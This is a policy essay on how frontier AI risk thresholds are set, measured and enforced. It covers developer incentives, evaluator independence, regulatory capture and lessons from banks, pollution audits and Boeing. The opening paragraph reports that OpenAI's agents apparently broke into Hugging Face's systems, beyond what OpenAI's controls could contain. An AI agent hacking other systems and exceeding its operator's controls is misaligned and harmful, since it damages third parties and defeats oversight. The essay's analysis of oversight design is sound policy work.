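A lawyer for the government could argue that the bill concerns risk, and that agents able to do this could have done far worse. Hugging Face distributes AI models to many other organisations, so an intruder who wanted to cause damage might have spread it well beyond one company. That is a reasonable argument that the risk was foreseeable, but the bill also requires the risk to be imminent, which is harder to show. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its own agents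 had probably carried it out. Nobody seems to have expected the attack, and it was over before anyone could have gone to a judge, so the government could have acted only by showing that another attack was close.

Other kinds of red line would have been quicker to apply. The companies that signed the Accord in September agreed to prevent their models from hacking into other systems. Under a behavioural rule like that, the break-in itself would cross the line, however much harm it caused. A line that compares abilities with safeguards would probably cover the breach too, since the agents' abilities clearly exceeded what OpenAI's controls could contain. But the behavioural rule treats trivial and disastrous intrusions alike, so officials would need discretion over how to respond, which the harm threshold was meant to limit.

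### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and check its safety practices and controls for themselves. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes their access as "employee-like" and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. Amodei had given the reason in September, in a passage that Ball quotes: Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

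This differs from METR's review, which McCandlish described as separate in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR interviewed employees and worked for about 11 weeks on internal data that Anthropic supplied. Someone working in the company's offices could in principle see a question arise before the company has decided how to present it. They could have confirmed the original date of the delayed training run, or sat in on the discussion of whether Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2.

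There is not yet an agreed way to pay evaluators. METR is funded by donations and charges no fee for its assessments, though developers give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research. Anthropic has proposed fees paid by developers at some times and public or pooled funding at others. Even an evaluator that charges nothing can face pressure, because while the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can withdraw access after an unwelcome report.

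What embedded evaluators may publish could matter more. In METR's review, for example, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

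McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His second reason is strong here, since publishing exactly what speeds up AI research would help bring about the danger METR was investigating. It would be a much weaker reason to withhold how often a model strays from its instructions. Where secrecy is justified, the developer could still show the full evidence to a second evaluator or to CAISI, so that at least one other body could test the conclusion. Under the terms METR had, an evaluator could tell the public that a line had probably been crossed but be unable to show why if the company disagreed.

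## Does a developer's part in the drafting distort the thresholds?

A developer's part in the drafting probably does distort the thresholds, and the evidence points more towards thresholds being too lax than too strict, although nobody has measured the size of the effect. A developer that helps write a threshold helps decide when it must give up revenue. It bears the full cost of stopping too early, while much of the harm from stopping too late falls on other people.

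### Why a developer would prefer a higher line

A company can't lose more than it owns, so if its model causes damage beyond that, the company goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. This changes the level of risk at which a developer would want to stop, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that releasing a model would bring its developer $10 billion in profit and its customers another $10 billion in benefits. The public as a whole, including the developer, would gain $20 billion. The developer owns $100 billion. Stopping makes sense once the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the gain from the release, which gives two different limits on the probability of disaster:

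public's limit = total benefit ÷ total harm

developer's limit = profit ÷ the part of the harm it would pay for

Suppose the developer expects to gain $10 billion from releasing a model and the public expects to gain $20 billion. A disaster would cost the public $1 trillion, but the developer would lose at most $100 billion. The public's limit on the probability of disaster is therefore 2%, and the developer's is 10%. At a probability of 5%, the developer expects to lose $5 billion, which is less than its gain, so it releases the model. The public expects to lose $50 billion, which is $30 billion more than its gain.

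| Cost of the disaster | Public's limit | Developer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 40% | 20% |
| $200 billion | 10% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 10% |
| $10 trillion | 0.2% | 10% |

The developer is stricter than the public about the smallest disaster, because it ignores what its customers gain. But its limit stops falling once the damage passes $100 billion, so it sets the same limit for a disaster ten times worse. Red lines are mostly meant for very large harms. The economic losses in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, are all above $100 billion.

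David Sacks, a prominent critic of Anthropic, argues that developers already have good reasons to be careful. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers punish unpredictable models. He is right about harms that a developer could pay for, but lawsuits do much less to prevent the harms in the bottom rows of the table. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker.

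In the example, the developer cares only about money. Real executives would have to live through a pandemic like everyone else, and some seem sincerely worried. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Sincere concern would lower the developer's limit, but the developer would still be tempted to choose the more convenient of two thresholds that both seem reasonable.

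Competition also affects the developer's limit. Suppose that $6 billion of the $10 billion in lost profit would come from customers leaving for a rival. A law that held back every developer would reduce the cost of stopping to $4 billion and the developer's limit to 4%, which is still twice the public's limit. A company can therefore sincerely want a stricter rule for the whole industry than it will follow alone, as Anthropic does with its waiting period.

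### Where bias can enter

A developer does not need to lie to shift a threshold. It only has to prefer the convenient option when it makes, or advises on, any of five choices:

- The unit. Anthropic's draft bill uses a harm threshold for suspending a model, which gives officials less to act on than the capability thresholds in Amodei's later essay.
- The level. A researcher at a European think tank described attempts by companies to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, so that fewer models would count as advanced. The interview is one of 17 by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*
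- The wording. The word "imminent" could decide whether the government can act before anyone plans an attack.
- The measurement. Results depend on how much computing a test allows, how it scores cheating, and who runs it.
- The revision. A developer can loosen a requirement just before having to meet it, as Anthropic did with its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

If each of the five choices raised the level of danger at which someone must act by 20%, that level would end up about two and a half times as high (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). A critic who examined any one choice might find little to object to.

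The choice of evaluator is especially contentious. Sacks says METR, which reviewed Anthropic's research this year, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, reports that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It adds that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The piece also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

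Ties like these are a good reason to disclose interests and use several evaluators. METR's conduct doesn't suggest that it favours Anthropic, since it said publicly that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The Accenture contract looks like the greater risk, because it is worth an average of $200 million a year and a firm hoping for a renewal has a reason not to upset its client.

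### The charge that Anthropic wants strict rules

Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. His accusation follows the classic theory of regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues trace to George Stigler's work in 1971. In that theory, established firms support tough requirements, such as licences, to keep newcomers out.

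In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On 13 September 2026, after Amodei's first essay on pacing AI development, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. He argued that they didn't need anyone's permission because they set the pace. He said that if they insisted on a regulatory framework first, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

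Anthropic has since done part of what he asked. It has delayed its next training run and put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it is better at flagging misuse, Freedom Bunker reports. Sacks responded to Amodei's essay of 30 November by asking whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for, and added that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious", according to Freedom Bunker. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay was generally poorly received outside Anthropic.

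The economic argument behind the charge is sound, though limited. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that an audit costs a large company about as much as a small one, so it burdens the small one more. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and at that rate the same bill would take about 0.15%.

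Anthropic responds to the accusation of regulatory capture by saying that the laws it supports exempt smaller developers. When Sacks attacked the company over California's SB 53, Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

#### Whom the rules would cover

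A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt from Anthropic's federal framework, because it falls below both the $500 million revenue floor and the $1 billion research floor. The exemption is therefore a good answer to Sacks on small companies, although it leaves a gap in safety.

The answer is weaker for a newcomer large enough to threaten Anthropic. Such a company would probably spend more than $1 billion on research well before it earned much, and the rules would then cover it. But a $50 million bill would be at most 5% of that spending, and computing power is a much bigger obstacle. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

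Companies that publish their models' weights have a better case. Townhall considers Meta the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process because its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Meta can easily afford an audit. It would have more trouble with Amodei's fifth rule, that safeguards must keep up with abilities, because users can strip safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The rule would therefore favour companies that, like Anthropic, keep their weights private.

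That rule might still be right. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy against the public interest. A rule that kept a dangerous open model off the market would serve the public even if Anthropic gained customers from it. To establish capture, Sacks would have to show that the rule was stricter than the danger warranted.

Anthropic's draft bill also fits poorly with the charge that the company is trying to burden its rivals. The bill would let officials suspend a model only with a judge's approval and proof of imminent catastrophe, and a company with that aim would be unlikely to propose such limits. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, thinks it is more accurate to call the bill "a bad joke" than a sincere attempt to prevent disasters. Sacks is right that Amodei's essay and his company's lobbying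 differ, but on the power to stop a model, the lobbying position is laxer than the essay, as we would expect from the incentive example.

Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. A LessWrong post, *Reverse regulatory capture*, uses that term for the tactic of alleging capture to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies that allege capture are sincere. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups tend to benefit from light rules. As with Anthropic, this is a reason to check his argument rather than reject it.

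### The case for letting developers help

A threshold written without the developers' inside knowledge could easily miss the real danger. But lawmakers can question developers as witnesses without letting them choose the limit, as the British committee did, or give outsiders access to the developers' records. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the outcome. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose a new expert agency with power to enforce rules on testing and transparency. The agency could build up some of this knowledge inside government, though it would need several years to hire and train enough people.

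Developers can also spot wording that would be impossible to apply. An official might require a model to give "no help" with biological weapons, and an engineer could explain that a basic chemistry lesson would break the rule. This advice is valuable, but developers can give it on somebody else's draft. If a developer writes the draft, outsiders have to notice what it left out, which is harder than objecting to what is there.

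Speed is a stronger argument for letting developers draft thresholds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained in June that legislation moves very slowly while AI advances "at a lightning pace". Anthropic had stronger protections against biological misuse for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before any federal law required them. Without voluntary thresholds, there might have been no such protections. The drawback is that the first text often becomes the starting point for everyone else's, as company frameworks did for SB 53. Anthropic wrote a compliance document for that law separate from its main policy, Zvi notes, so even the legal duty may not apply to the commitments that guide the company's decisions.

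Finally, Anthropic supports rules that would bind it. It was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly before the bill passed, and Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". This support deserves some credit, particularly Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would have slowed Anthropic's recent work. The draft bill is weaker evidence of goodwill, because no known release by Anthropic would clearly have met the bill's test for a suspension.

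Amodei also had a strategic reason to propose rules in November. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democratic leaders who take over Congress in January have joined calls for AI legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar already have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei may believe in his proposal, but a company that expects a law will also want to propose its own version, and his is much milder than a ban.

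### What researchers have found about company influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts, mostly Americans, from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influence policy through agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence through academic research in 10. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, but only a minority thought that companies had already captured US policy.

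These are impressions from a small group, and the interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place more than two years before the current drafting began. Still, the experts' main fear is closer to the incentive example than to Sacks's charge.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a harsher conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The most common patterns were trying to control the public story, mostly through claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", and evading existing law or interpreting it contentiously.

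The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and an article that fits a pattern doesn't prove that any rule changed. The leading complaint, that regulation is excessive, is far from what Anthropic says in public. The study is therefore better evidence about the industry as a whole than about Anthropic, the company now most active in proposing thresholds.

The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt that companies sway officials by overwhelming them with technical material. The researchers used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. After adjusting for the length of the comments, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied more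 research and legal sources.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. This finding does not cover private contact. Anthropic circulated its draft bill privately, and public comments would not show what its staff told legislators. Counting citations also misses the developers' most valuable evidence, which is often unpublished. Even in public proceedings, citations are only a rough guide to influence. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

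Developers can also try to influence the rules through political spending. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late September, AI companies had spent at least $55.7 million ahead of the midterm elections. This spending shows that the companies care who writes the rules, but not what they got for the money. They disagree about regulation, so they may also have paid for opposing aims.

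### The pressure of a stock market listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so the people who interpret its thresholds can now see each day how the share price responds to their decisions. The company closed that first day worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Its seven founders together own about 10% of it, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. If a safety delay cut the share price to a tenth below the offer price, they would lose about $15 billion on paper.

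Anthropic's computing commitments add to the pressure. At the rate of the first half of 2026, the company would need almost 28 years of revenue to cover the $900 billion it has committed. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone, but it has to keep growing for the company to meet those commitments. A long halt at a red line would interrupt that growth while many of the payments would still be due. Investors also worried about a regulatory crackdown by the new Congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, and that worry gives the company's managers a reason to prefer a narrow law.

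A stock market listing can also encourage caution. A company worth more than $1 trillion has much more to lose from a disaster than one worth $100 billion, so its owners have a reason to be careful about larger harms. A very severe pandemic could still cost more than the company is worth. Public companies must also disclose material risks, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight.

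Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the training delay. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to join them, according to InfoCom. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic was therefore making a real sacrifice soon after its shares began trading. But investors had already read in the prospectus about a delay of more than a month, so the announcement should not have surprised them much. A harder test would be an unexpected halt that made the company miss its revenue forecasts.

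### Telling honest revisions from self-serving ones

Developers need to revise their thresholds as tests go out of date and researchers learn more about the dangers, so the eight revisions to Anthropic's policy are weak evidence of distortion. Counting the stricter and looser changes doesn't help much either, since one large concession can outweigh several small improvements. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, which mattered more than most of the other changes combined.

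The timing of a revision is more informative, because a revision is easier to trust if the company makes it before it knows how its next model will score. Anthropic's February rewrite came two weeks after a close call on whether a model had reached its threshold for automated research. The rewrite had probably been under way for some time, so the timing may be a coincidence, but outsiders have no way to check.

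A company should also base a change on evidence that others can examine, and on reasoning it would accept if the same reasoning supported the opposite change. Anthropic argued in 2025 that model theft by sophisticated insiders was not the main danger at its ASL-3 level. If that was an honest judgment, new evidence of such thefts should lead the company to restore the protection, even if that delays a release.

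Two rules would make self-serving changes harder. First, a developer could report each model's results under both the old and new wording for a year, so that readers could see whether the revision changed the outcome. Second, any change that loosened a requirement could take effect only after 90 days, while stricter wording would apply immediately. Under the second rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but it would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old standard or wait until August. Approval by someone with no stake in the release would also help, though Anthropic's board can't fully provide that because it also answers to shareholders.

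Even with these rules, outsiders would rarely learn a company's motive. Concern about safety would explain Anthropic's six-week delay, but so would a wish to win goodwill before Congress writes a law. The negotiations over wording are also mostly private.

Nobody has written two sets of thresholds for the same models, one with developers and one without, so the difference cannot be measured directly. The closest comparison is with the thresholds proposed by Anterola and colleagues, and the result is mixed. They set a threshold for hacking, which Anthropic does not, but their limit for automated research is looser than Anthropic's in at least one respect. They also derived that limit from Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, so it is not independent of developers' drafting.

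## What do other industries show about firms that set or measure their own limits?

Firms in other industries tend to understate a danger when they measure it themselves or choose who measures it, even if a public body has set the limit. Studies of German banks and of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat have measured this effect. In Gujarat, changing who picked, paid and checked the auditors removed most of the false reports. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft are weaker evidence, because nobody can know whether they would still have happened if the regulator had done all the work itself.

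Each case involves setting a limit, measuring against it and enforcing it. A government can delegate one of these tasks and keep the others.

| Case | Who set the limit | Who measured | Who enforced | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German banks | Regulators | The banks, using models that supervisors had approved | Bank supervisors | Measurement, which supervisors did not correct |
| Gujarat audits before the reform | Government | Auditors whom the plants chose and paid | The state pollution regulator | Measurement, which left the regulator without reliable reports |
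| Boeing 737 MAX | The aviation regulator | Partly Boeing employees acting for the regulator | The aviation regulator | Measurement and oversight; the rules also missed the danger |
| Company policies on frontier AI | The developer | Mostly the developer | The developer | Too early to say |

AI developers do all three jobs under their own policies, so they have more room to be lenient with themselves than the banks, the factories or Boeing had.

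### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. Banks tend to want less of it than is best for society, partly because deposit insurance and possible bailouts shift some of their losses to other people, so regulators set a minimum.

Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could either accept a standard minimum capital charge for its business loans or use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Regulators wrote the formula that turned this probability into required capital, and supervisors had to approve every model. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the main study used their own models, but they were the largest and made about half the loans.

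These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, a bank's estimates therefore determined its required capital for some loans but not for others. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared the two groups of loans from 2008 to 2012.

| Loans at the 45 banks | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
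|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined the required capital | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Estimate did not affect the required capital | 2.62% | 2.17% |

Where a low estimate saved the bank money, defaults were 47% higher than predicted. Where it saved nothing, the banks were slightly too pessimistic.

The two groups might have contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. If a firm had borrowed from two of the banks and only one had moved its loan to the new system, both banks were still estimating the same thing, because a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of them. The estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29% lower than the others. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed 76% more capital (€34.7 billion) for the unsecured part of their loans if their estimates had matched actual defaults.

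The bias was largest for loans with low default estimates, where the formula gave banks the most benefit from a small further reduction. Among the quarter of loans that looked safest, the banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Banks with little capital to spare also gave lower estimates than better-funded banks did for the same firm.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they consider an innocent explanation. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model happens to give the lowest estimate of risk may offer the best terms and win the loan, so its loans will look safer than they are. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer (8.8% compared with 7.9%), which suggests they knew about at least some of the risk.

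Supervisors missed this bias partly because they examined hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. The approved models were also slightly better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, so they could look sound while underestimating the overall level of risk. Banks did not noticeably cut their risk estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, and the bias came mainly from new loans, for which supervisors had no earlier estimate to compare.

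The later Basel III rules limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital below the standard amount. Behn and colleagues doubt that replacing the banks' models with the supervisors' own would have been enough, because banks would adapt to any fixed formula.

The German case is also relevant to David Sacks's charge that complicated rules favour large companies. Only large banks could afford the new system, and afterwards they increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. But they gained because the system was lax for the banks that joined it, rather than too strict for their rivals.

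### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The government sets the pollution limits, a private auditor measures the factory's emissions, and the state regulator punishes violations. Until a later reform, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but these safeguards did little. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

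Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
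- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some factories under the old rules. Auditors at those factories had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Most of the auditors' figures for that pollutant fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

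The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Emissions fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). But the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. This matches how the regulator enforced the limits. It rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its power when a reading was slightly over the limit, but it usually did so when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest measurement seems to have changed behaviour mainly where a factory risked a serious penalty.

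The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the figures if there were no rechecks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment.

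They estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per factory and brings benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to show whether auditors and checkers would eventually collude. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 but did not put it into force until January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that the guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random.

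### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new aircraft is safe enough to carry passengers. Under a programme Congress had mandated, it delegated part of this work to manufacturers, according to Good Morning America, so Boeing employees did some of the checks on Boeing's designs for the FAA. The FAA kept the final decision, and in March 2017 it approved the first 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had already certified. The MAX was the twelfth such version of the 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

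A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, automatic flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash.

After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee blamed mistaken technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Good Morning America reported that investigators also found Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and extra pilot training. FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation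 Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

The rules were also inadequate. The MAX met the FAA's requirements, and the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the problem was that it was "compliant and not safe". The FAA had kept the jobs of setting and enforcing the limit, and it did both badly. One reason may be that it depended on the manufacturer to tell it which parts of the design deserved attention.

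The majority party's staff wrote the report, and Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, denied that the system was broken, though he accepted that it could improve. An investigation of two crashes also cannot show how many dangerous designs the delegated engineers caught, so the case is good evidence of how delegation can fail but weak evidence of how often it does.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened delegation without ending it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. It may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a command from the pilot.

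### What carries over to frontier AI

The closest parallel with frontier AI is the incentive to underestimate risk. A lower estimate of risk let a bank hold less capital, and a lower estimate of a model's abilities can save a developer months of delay. The German and Indian results suggest that regulators should expect some bias even from developers whose staff are honest. They should expect the most bias where a small change in the result makes a large difference to the company and nobody can easily check the result.

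Manipulation of measurements will be much harder to detect among AI developers. Duflo and colleagues could see that auditors' figures bunched just below the limit because they had readings from hundreds of factories. There are too few AI developers to reveal such a pattern, and a single figure just below a limit, such as the 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic against a threshold of two, is not evidence of manipulation.

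Supervisors could also compare the banks' predictions with actual defaults. Suppose an AI developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its models at 1% when it is really 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to reveal the error, because that outcome is about 90% likely at the 1% rate and still about 60% likely at the 5% rate. A regulator can check a capability test much sooner by having another team repeat it, which is another reason to base red lines on capabilities.

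A capability test is less dependable than a pollution reading. An engineer who measures the same chimney twice with the same equipment should get similar readings, and the method will still work next year. Two AI evaluators who run the same test might also agree, but both could miss an ability that better tools would reveal, and the test may become too easy within months.

### Design choices for AI evaluators

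A public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each developer at random. The developer could object to a real conflict of interest, such as an evaluator's contract with a rival, but could not otherwise refuse or dismiss the evaluator. With perhaps six developers and only a few qualified evaluators, the same pairings would recur fairly often, but an evaluator would not lose the work by reporting unfavorable results. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That probably applies to evaluators working inside an AI company, who might serve for two years with no immediate second term.

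Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, from which the public body would pay evaluators a fixed fee. The fee should cover the full cost of the work, including computing power, because an underpaid evaluator will be tempted to skip the expensive tests. If the developer paid the evaluator directly, as Anthropic's draft bill allows, the evaluator would have a reason to please the developer. The industry-funded self-regulator that several companies favour could collect the levy, provided its members did not choose their own evaluators.

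There are few enough frontier models that a second team could recheck every one, instead of a random fifth. The team could repeat a random selection of the tests and spend the rest of its time looking for abilities that the first team missed. The developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the tested model, so that it couldn't blame different results on an update. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would be risky, because evaluators could earn it by copying each other's methods. It would be safer to reward evaluators for finding problems that another team can reproduce.

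The public body should also set the limits and decide which models and changes need a full review. Even aviation's one-in-a-billion limit protects nobody if a manufacturer can classify a dangerous system as minor. An AI developer could similarly describe a much stronger model as an update to an old one. Evaluators should therefore be able to request a review themselves and report dangers that no existing test covers.

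Developers could still use their own risk models, subject to a public minimum, much as banks do under Basel III. For example, any model that completed a standard simulated attack on a corporate network would need at least a fixed level of security, even if the developer's analysis put the risk lower. The public body could also compare what a company tells it about a model with what the company tells customers and investors, as Behn and colleagues did with the banks' interest rates. This would make it harder for a company to advertise a model's skill at finding software flaws while reporting that the same model is weak at hacking.

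None of this would change much unless developers expected to face a penalty. In Gujarat, accurate reports did little to clean up factories that the regulator was unlikely to punish. The law should therefore specify in advance what happens after an evaluator's finding, such as a pause in release until a second team has checked the result.

The rules would also have to change faster than Gujarat's did. The regulator there took about three years to put an approved reform into force, and in that time an AI test could go from impossible to trivial. A legislature could write the limits on harm, the evaluators' rights and the penalties into law, and let the public body replace the tests every few months.
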